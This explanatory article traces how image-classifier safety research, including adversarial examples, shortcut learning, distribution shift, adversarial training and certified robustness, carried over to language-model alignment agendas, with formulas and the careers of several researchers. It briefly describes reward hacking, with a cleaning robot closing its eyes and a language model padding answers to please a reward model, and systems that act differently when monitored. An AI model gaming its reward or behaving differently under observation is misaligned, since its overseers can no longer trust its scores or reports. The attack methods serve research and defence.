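# What AI safety research on computer vision passed on to the study of language models

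## Why was so much early safety research done on images?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to find and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems. From about 2013 to 2022, researchers did much of it on image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label such as "cow" or "stop sign". Attention has since moved to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of the vocabulary and testing practices from the image work carried over. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies three kinds of safety research. Robustness research studies systems that usually work well but fail under particular conditions. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a model, and reward learning research looks for better ways to tell a model what people want. The best-known image work, in which classifiers were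 fooled or confused, was robustness research.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

Training begins with pictures that people have already labelled. The classifier is a neural network: many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Pixel values go in at one end, and a probability for each possible label comes out at the other. A formula called the loss then measures how wrong the answer was. The usual choice is

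loss = −log(probability given to the correct label).

When a picture shows a cow, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "cow" a probability of 0.01. Calculus shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changed, and the list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on other batches of pictures many thousands of times.

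An image network learns to recognize a cow without anyone describing one to it. Its first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Training keeps whatever features lower the loss, whether or not a person would have chosen them.

A large network can fit its training pictures so closely that its score on them means little. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled pictures before training, called the held-out test set, and measure errors only on those. According to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the first person to do this may have been Woody Bledsoe. Around 1960, he took handwritten characters from 50 people, trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. The program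 got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

The test score is informative about future pictures only if they resemble the test pictures. Formally, the assumption is that all examples come independently from the same distribution, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) puts at the centre of traditional machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that in practice researchers shuffle a single collection and split it at random. This makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either set more like the world.

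The makers of MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, deliberately made its training and test data similar. The US standards institute NIST had collected training digits from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and test digits from 500 high school students. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that an early trial of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' writing significantly harder. To give the training and test sets similar distributions, MNIST's makers mixed the two groups in both sets, while keeping each writer's digits in only one (Yadav and Bottou, *Cold Case*, 2019). This made MNIST more useful for comparing methods, but it removed the one part of the original test that showed how well a classifier handled writing from a new population.

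Reusing the same test set turned out to do little damage, although textbooks had long warned that researchers would end up tuning their models to it. Safety researchers had far more reason to worry about the resemblance assumption. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had been lost for some 25 years, and a standard network that misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits misclassified 1.08% of the recovered ones. The test's ranking of different classifiers also stayed broadly reliable.

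### Why pictures became the standard material

Image data were available, and everyone used the same data. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, supplied the categories for a yearly contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest with 1,000 categories and one correct label per photograph, in which entrants submitted predictions and the organisers kept the test labels secret. More than fifty institutions took part in the first five years. An entry could offer five labels per photograph and was counted wrong only if all five missed. By that measure, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person.

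The 2012 winner came from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with 60 million weights, trained on two consumer graphics cards. Its success turned most of the field towards deep networks and changed which failures seemed worth studying. Goodfellow points out that before about 2013 mistakes were normal, so nobody found it remarkable that a classifier could be made to fail. Once classifiers scored near human level, a bizarre error on an easy picture needed explaining.

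Image experiments also required few resources. CIFAR-10, a popular small dataset, contains tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Checking the answers took almost no work. A very slightly altered photograph of a panda is still a photograph of a panda, so the old label applies and no one has to look at the picture again, whereas changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning. Goodfellow called the study of these small changes the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories, and warned in the same lecture that it was a tool for basic research with little bearing on practical security. Human checking was also imperfect, since few people can name a dhole, an Asian wild dog that is one of the contest's 1,000 categories.

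Some researchers chose images with larger risks in mind. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) acknowledges that people who think about AI safety usually think about systems far more intelligent than humans. It recommends altered images as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on immediately, because even simple systems already behaved in ways their designers did not intend. The image classifier was a stand-in for more advanced systems, and the value of the work for language models depends on how good a stand-in it was.

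Developers were also building image models for uses where errors could hurt people, such as reading medical scans and recognising road signs for self-driving cars. The harm from a missed tumour or a misread sign is easy to understand.

### Attack, shortcut, shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, often by a change a person would not notice. The change can also be obvious. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier take it for a different sign, chosen in advance, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that the result did not extend to standard detectors, which have to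 find the sign within a whole scene rather than only name it. Fooling a classifier, which is one component, did not show that the stickers would fool a car.

A classifier can also be right for a bad reason. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the classifier is meant to recognize. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well at finding cows by detecting grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recognition service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". A held-out test set from the same collection cannot reveal this problem, because its cows mostly stand on grass too.

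Image classifiers can also fail when their surroundings change in ordinary ways. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Beery and colleagues measured its effect using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the sites named the wrong animal 19% of the time on new pictures from those same sites, and 41% of the time at nine sites it had never seen. The region and species were the same across sites, but the backgrounds, lighting and cameras differed.

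These worries overlap, because a shift in the data can expose a shortcut the model has learned. If a model relies on grass to recognize cows, that reliance stays hidden until a cow appears somewhere else. An attacker causes a shift on purpose. Natural shifts rarely repeat the same input, but Goodfellow notes that an attacker who finds one input that works can send it every time.

### How a language model differs

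Training a language model starts in a similar way. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is −log(probability given to the token that actually came next), and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. At this stage, called pretraining, the model is in effect a classifier whose labels are the tokens, of which there are tens of thousands or more.

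The text itself supplies the labels, though, so developers can train on whatever text they can collect. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, whereas the ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million images.

A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions and decline dangerous requests, developers train it further. In one common method people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its loss is

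−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of the other),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the result. Such further training now matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to it and to extra computing power at the time of use, and Anthropic describes "substantial post-training" of Claude Opus 4.7 towards the values in its constitution, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

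The score is a proxy for what people want, and training can raise it without bringing the model closer to what they want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training signal or test without doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model gives them higher scores.

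An image classifier's output is also easier to judge than a language model's. It is one label from a fixed list, and it is right or wrong. A language model asked to write a letter to a landlord could give countless acceptable answers, and whether a reply is harmful can be a matter of judgement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, regard this lack of a single well-defined task as a main reason why security research is harder on language models than it was on images.

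Many language models also work as agents, taking actions over many steps with limited human supervision. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists tests of programming, operating a computer and coordinating several agents. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier sees next, but an agent that deletes the wrong file in its third step faces a different situation in its fourth. Its inputs depend on its own earlier behaviour, so the assumption of independent examples also fails.

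### What it takes for an idea to carry over

An idea from image research can carry over to language models in one respect and not in another, so it helps to consider the concept, the technical method and the standard of evidence separately. A concept carries over if it describes a failure that language models really have. A technical method, such as an algorithm for finding attacks or training against them, carries over if it still works when the input is text and the output is prose. Whether a standard of evidence carries over depends on whether researchers demand the same kind of proof before they believe a claim, and whether they can still obtain it.

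The idea behind the held-out test set also applies to language models, because a good score on material a model has trained on is poor evidence of how it will do on new material. But randomly splitting one labelled collection into training and test sets works much less well for them. A model trained on much of the internet may already have seen the test questions, and outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. Rando and colleagues even write that the held-out test set in the old sense "no longer really exists".

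Language model research has only partly kept the earlier standard of evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best previous result on a shared test. Developers of language models still report such scores and expect them from rivals. But companies often update their models without notice, so one team may be unable to repeat another's measurement. Rankings have also become less stable. Image classifiers kept much the same order across datasets, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, but in popular tests that combine many language tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders.

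Rando and colleagues similarly divide the difficulties into defining problems, solving them and evaluating solutions, and argue that all three have become harder. Much could still have carried over, since a concept can be harder to define and still refer to something real. Some failures to carry over also mislead no one. An algorithm that needs continuous pixel values will not run on words, so its users quickly discover the problem. An idea misleads when it appears to fit. For example, someone might treat a language model's high test score as evidence about its performance on unseen data, as the ImageNet contestants did with their scores, when the test answers were in the training text.

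## By what routes did image research enter alignment agendas?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and an alignment agenda lists problems that its authors want other researchers to work on. Some of those problems came directly from image research through the papers that set the agendas. Others came through people who changed jobs, or through the laboratories and funders that decided what counted as safety research.

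### How much safety research was about images?

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, measured AI safety research using CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used terms such as "adversarial example", "explainable" or "reward learning". They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by checking a random sample of papers from each. The eight clusters held 15,197 papers.

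| Area | Clusters | Papers | Most cited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Two papers, from 2014 and 2015, that introduced adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | A 2014 paper on seeing inside image networks |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | A 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations |

One cluster of 4,406 papers, 29% of the total, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Some of those papers covered attacks on speech or text systems, but the classic examples used photographs. The most cited interpretability paper, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, had more than twice as many citations as the next. Little of the research was about language. Toner and Acharya shortlisted one cluster of 548 papers on language processing but dropped it because only about 16% of their sample seemed relevant. The eight clusters together made up less than 1%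 of AI research.

Toner and Acharya's search terms favoured research on attacks. The terms included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", because that phrase is common throughout machine learning. The search therefore had no term aimed at work like the wildlife-camera study, in which a classifier did worse at sites that were not in its training data. Toner and Acharya also wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn researchers away from related problems.

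Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, got a different picture by reading papers one at a time. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and closed the search on 1 November 2023. They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. They then sorted these by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the eight types were:

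1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret
3. system misspecification, such as getting the requirements wrong
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that don't match people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration, where a system tries dangerous actions while learning
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, a form of distribution shift
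8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

Adversarial attacks rank sixth here, although they dominated the citation map. One likely reason is that the search included the word "robust", which statisticians have long used for methods that tolerate bad data, and their papers would enlarge the first category. That category still includes image research, since one of the works Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose to represent it is a benchmark of corrupted and perturbed pictures.

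Their review left out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers hold many of their debates. One of its best-known findings, reported in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), is that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with human extinction. But the people most concerned with extinction often published in the places the review excluded. A follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and other groups and from individual authors, but still left out blog posts.

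Citation counts have a more basic limit as evidence of influence, because authors can cite papers they took nothing from, and ideas can spread without citations. The best-known agenda paper of the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is in none of the eight clusters. Toner and Acharya found it in a separate cluster of writing about the future of AI, where only Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was cited more often. Its citation links put the paper closer to futurism than to attacks on image classifiers, yet it took an idea from those attacks and changed what the idea meant.

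### What the agenda papers borrowed

Amodei and colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that talk of superintelligence had made discussion of AI accidents needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on. They illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
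- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owners can't check every decision about what to throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office.

Adversarial examples are not one of the five. Attacks by outsiders appear only near the end, in a list of related topics, under "security". But Amodei and colleagues also discuss adversarial examples under reward hacking, and there the attacker disappears. Suppose the robot's reward depends on whether a room is tidy. Nobody can write a formula for tidiness, so the developers train a neural network to judge it. If small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, something similar can fool the judge. Its score has two parts:

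learned score = true value + error.

Training can raise the robot's score by making the room tidier, or by finding situations in which the judge's score is much too high. Ordinary training can therefore find the kind of errors that someone attacking an image classifier searches for deliberately.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested using a defence from image research, adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks found against it. They warned that it would solve only part of the problem, because adversarial examples were "just one manifestation of reward hacking". The worry about reward hacking began outside image research. They also trace it to theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards, and to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In one older case, an evolutionary algorithm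 meant to design a circuit that kept time produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Image research added evidence that the kind of network likely to act as judge had errors that were easy to find.

The problem of distributional shift came less from vision research. The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is speech recognition. A system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but remains confident in its wrong answers, which some of the authors had seen firsthand. The paper says that a system in new conditions should often perform well, and should also detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A classifier's accuracy on new images measures how well it performs, but not whether it can detect its own poor performance.

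*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list with five years of hindsight and drew much more heavily on image research. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the institutions and software around a model. It also broadened several familiar image problems. To the stop sign altered with an attacker's stickers, it added signs without stickers that a car should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. It extended the problem of planted triggers from face recognition, where a particular piece of jewellery could get its wearer past the system, to language models, where a trigger could set off a series of destructive actions. It also proposed using anomaly detectors to catch deceptive models and people misusing AI, although the detectors still could not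 reliably recognise random noise as unlike the photographs they had been trained on.

Hendrycks and colleagues also criticised most image research on attacks for allowing only small changes. The altered picture had to stay within a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed small distance of the original. They pointed out that real attackers have no reason to obey this rule. Malicious software doesn't need to resemble a particular harmless program, and someone trying to get past a copyright detector can rotate the picture.

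The point about learned rewards, one item among many in 2016, became a main reason to study attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues called reward hacking "proxy gaming" and wanted researchers to make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes. An appendix rates twelve problems from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Proxy gaming gets the top score for importance, while adversarial robustness gets the middle one. Adversarial robustness is also the only problem with the lowest score for neglect, which meant that it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. However, they considered research on unforeseen kinds of attack fairly neglected.

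Some researchers also put concerns about advanced AI into terms that image researchers would accept. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the 2021 paper because most academics would have stopped reading. They instead hinted at human extinction or wrote "permanent catastrophe". He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and expected interesting problems and prestige to recruit them better than philosophical arguments. A later forum post by Hendrycks and a co-author also describes much of the intended audience as unreceptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This makes the 2021 paper harder to use as evidence of what its authors thought mattered most, since they may have chosen some problems partly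 for their appeal to these readers. However, Hendrycks did individually connect nearly every problem on the list, including adversarial robustness, to extinction risk.

### Researchers who moved

The most direct route was Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) describes joining Google Brain in 2018 after his doctorate and leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, initially for a year, to continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He expected to have more effect at a company where he could influence large models before their release, and he felt that DeepMind's leadership had made security research harder to publish. His interests have since widened. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists scheming and deception among them in its profile *Nicholas Carlini*, and he has warned alignment researchers about how little progress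 the image field made in defending against attacks. He was still at Anthropic in 2026 (Willison, 2026).

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, co-wrote a 2018 paper showing that rotating and shifting a picture was enough to fool an image classifier. He then took leave to work at OpenAI, where he led the preparedness team, whose job, according to NBC Connecticut, was to track and protect against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Those risks are very different from rotated pictures, so whatever he brought from image research was probably more a way of testing systems than a particular problem. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reports, and told journalists at the time that he would still do safety work. By August 2026 the company had reportedly disbanded the team, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns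 and Past Incident* (2026).

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University moved from image research into oversight. In 2019 he helped develop a method for certifying that small changes to a picture cannot alter a classifier's answer. OpenAI appointed him to its board in 2024, and he later became chair of the board's safety and security committee.

Dan Hendrycks helped build the benchmark of corrupted pictures mentioned above. According to his 2023 summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, he completed a doctorate at Berkeley under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, then became director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Steinhardt co-wrote both agendas, the 2016 paper while at Stanford and the 2021 paper while at Berkeley, and in between he worked on provable defences against adversarial examples. John Schulman of OpenAI was the only other person to co-write both. Chris Olah, who was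 at Google Brain in 2016, later studied image networks in the circuits programme, then led similar work on language models at Anthropic, which he co-founded.

These careers put people who knew the image literature in or close to the companies that build language models, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies did with that knowledge.

### Funders and laboratories

Acknowledgements record contacts that don't appear in citation maps. Amodei and colleagues thank Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both founding papers on adversarial examples, for discussions. They also thank Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on the paper. Five years later, Hendrycks had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation when he wrote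 *Unsolved Problems*.

Funders and laboratories also helped decide which papers would count as safety research. Toner and Acharya took their three areas from a list of topics for Open Philanthropy's fellowship and from a 2018 article in which DeepMind staff divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The DeepMind article put adversarial inputs under robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also built their eight risk types on DeepMind's categories. The two surveys are therefore less independent than they look, and neither can show that the people who wrote thousands of papers on image attacks thought of themselves as working on AI safety.

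Reward learning research was also often relevant to alignment without being motivated by it. Toner and Acharya included it because it bears on how to give a system the right goal, a central concern of alignment. But they found that much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users, and they judged it a more awkward fit for "AI safety" than robustness was.

### Was it alignment work at all?

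Alignment researchers disagreed about whether vision robustness belonged in their field. Hendrycks thought it did, and warned that the safety community would not grow if its members were to "actively exclude or sneer at people" who worked on attacks. He considered robustness a core problem that remained unsolved even for handwritten digits, the simplest setting. Classifiers handled digits easily under normal conditions, but nobody had built one that was reliable on unusual inputs. A powerful system trained against a learned reward would find weaknesses of the same kind.

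Others regarded robustness as ordinary capability research. They argued that a company selling self-driving cars already wants them to work in the rain, so safety money would pay for something the market provides anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but argued that those reasons don't extend to rare events beyond past experience. The objection is stronger against work on everyday conditions than against work on attacks. Adversarial training tends to lower a classifier's accuracy on normal pictures, so a company interested only in ordinary performance has little reason to use it.

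Another objection was that work on robustness distracted people from goals and deception. The 2016 paper gives this view some support, because it separates accidents caused by a wrong objective from those in which the objective is right but the system handles its situation badly. A cleaning robot with perfect vision would still close its eyes if its reward depended on seeing no mess. Image classifiers were also of little use for studying deception. Hendrycks and colleagues took their examples of systems that behave differently under observation from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and from simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored.

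Much of the disagreement depends on where a system's objective comes from. If people can specify the right goal exactly, better perception doesn't improve it. But if a neural network supplies the score, as a reward model does for many language models, its errors affect what the language model learns to do, and looking for those errors is alignment work by any definition. This supports Hendrycks's case for studying attacks on reward models. It gives much less support for studying attacks that make small changes to an existing input, which took up most of the image research, because a language model in training can produce any text and doesn't have to stay close to an original.

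## What did ten years of adversarial examples in images establish?

Making a classifier withstand small changes to a picture is a narrow problem but precise enough to study mathematically. Over about ten years, researchers learned to fool classifiers almost at will with such changes, and to defend against some of them. They also published many defences that did not work.

### The first attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

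minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. An exact search is impractical, so the attack uses an approximate one, in which gradients guide changes to the picture while the weights stay fixed. In training, gradients are used to adjust the weights.

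Szegedy and colleagues made small changes to photographs of quite different things, and the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest labelled them "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For each picture they tried, on every network, the researchers found a change that made the network mislabel it.

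Random noise did much less damage than deliberate changes. One network still classified handwritten digits correctly 51% of the time when the noise was strong enough to make them hardly readable. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large fooled the networks they targeted every time.

Attacks built on one network also worked on others, a property called attack transferability. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained small networks on each half. Attacks built on a network from one half caused a network from the other to misclassify 5.9% of the altered digits. When they enlarged the changes by roughly 60%, the figure rose to 43%, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same size. An attacker who cannot see inside a system may therefore still be able to attack it by building the attack on a substitute.

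Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were rare but could be found near almost any ordinary picture, much as there are rational numbers near every real number. A simpler explanation was published a year later.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the image "panda" if the score is above zero.

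A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 pixel values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Suppose that the values run from 0 to 1, that every weight has size 0.01, and that some weights are positive and others negative. The attacker may move each value by 8/255, or eight brightness steps. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one. All the effects then push in the same direction:

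change in score = ε × m × n = 8/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47,

where ε is the change to each value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by chance, so most of its effects cancel. Its typical total grows only with the square root of n:

8/255 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.12.

A standard two-class classifier is more than 99% confident at a score of 5, so an attack that shifts the score by 47 would overturn almost any answer, while noise that shifts it by 0.12 would hardly matter. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy pictures and still be easy to attack. The gap widens with resolution, because quadrupling the number of values in the image quadruples the effect of the attack but only doubles that of the noise.

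Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights:

altered picture = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

L is the loss, and ∇ₓL lists how fast it rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each value. This "fast gradient sign method" needs one gradient calculation per picture. Changing each pixel value by ε = 0.007 changed a network's answer for a photograph of a panda. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, which people could still read easily, one network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

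Near-linearity also offered an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights, so a change that makes one misclassify an image should tend to make others misclassify it too. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

### Training against the attack

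The new attack took so little compute that Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples throughout training. This adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

But a network can learn to resist one weak attack and remain helpless against a stronger one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by stating what a defence should achieve against every permitted change:

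min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, here any that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner "max" gives the highest loss L that any allowed change can cause. E averages this worst-case loss over pictures, and the outer "min" selects the weights that make the average as small as possible.

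Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly taking a small step that raised the loss, then moving any pixel value that had passed its limit back to that limit. They used seven steps per picture during training. Each step needs its own gradient, so this takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, an undefended network classified 95.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a defended network classified 87.3% correctly. The defended network's accuracy fell to 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% under attacks of one, seven and twenty steps. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because someone may find a better attack.

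Mądry and colleagues thought their limit was close to the true value. For each of several pictures, they started the attack from 100,000 random points, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. They also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach", a claim that has held up less well than the conjecture.

### Certificates

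A certificate avoids the problem of unknown attacks by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Until 2019, most methods could certify only small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, produced useful certificates for ImageNet classifiers. (Kolter is the researcher who later joined OpenAI's board.)

Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks an ordinary classifier to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. That answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

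R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is about 0.58.

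The proof is simplest with two labels. An attacker who moves the picture a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Because the old and new clouds overlap, the winning label cannot lose all its support at once. In the worst case its probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half while d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when there are only two labels. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works, so the method applies to networks of any size.

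Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Correct, with certificate | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, is about a third of a brightness step per value. The attack in the linear example, which moved every value by eight steps, has a length of about 12.

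The certificates also depend on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 0.15 seconds to classify a picture using 100 copies and no certificate.

### Flaws in the network or patterns in the data?

If near-linearity is the cause, adversarial examples are a side effect of how people build networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead traced them to the data, proposing that images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do help predict the label.

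In their terms, a feature f is any number that a network can compute from a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y × f(x) ] > 0.

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the most damaging permitted change:

E[ min_{δ∈S} y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features.

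To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They gave each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set a new label chosen at random, then altered the picture imperceptibly until a standard network gave that label. A dog picture relabelled "cat", for example, was altered until the network answered "cat". A person would have learned nothing about cats from these pictures, but a new network trained on them got 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures right, when guessing would have given 10%. A network trained on the original pictures with their correct labels got 95.3%.

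A second version of the experiment largely answers the objection that traces of the visible content might have leaked into the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be relabeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then label real dogs "cat" and fail the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

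The theory also accounts for transferability, since different networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned the most from it were also the most easily fooled by attacks built on another network when they were trained on ordinary data.

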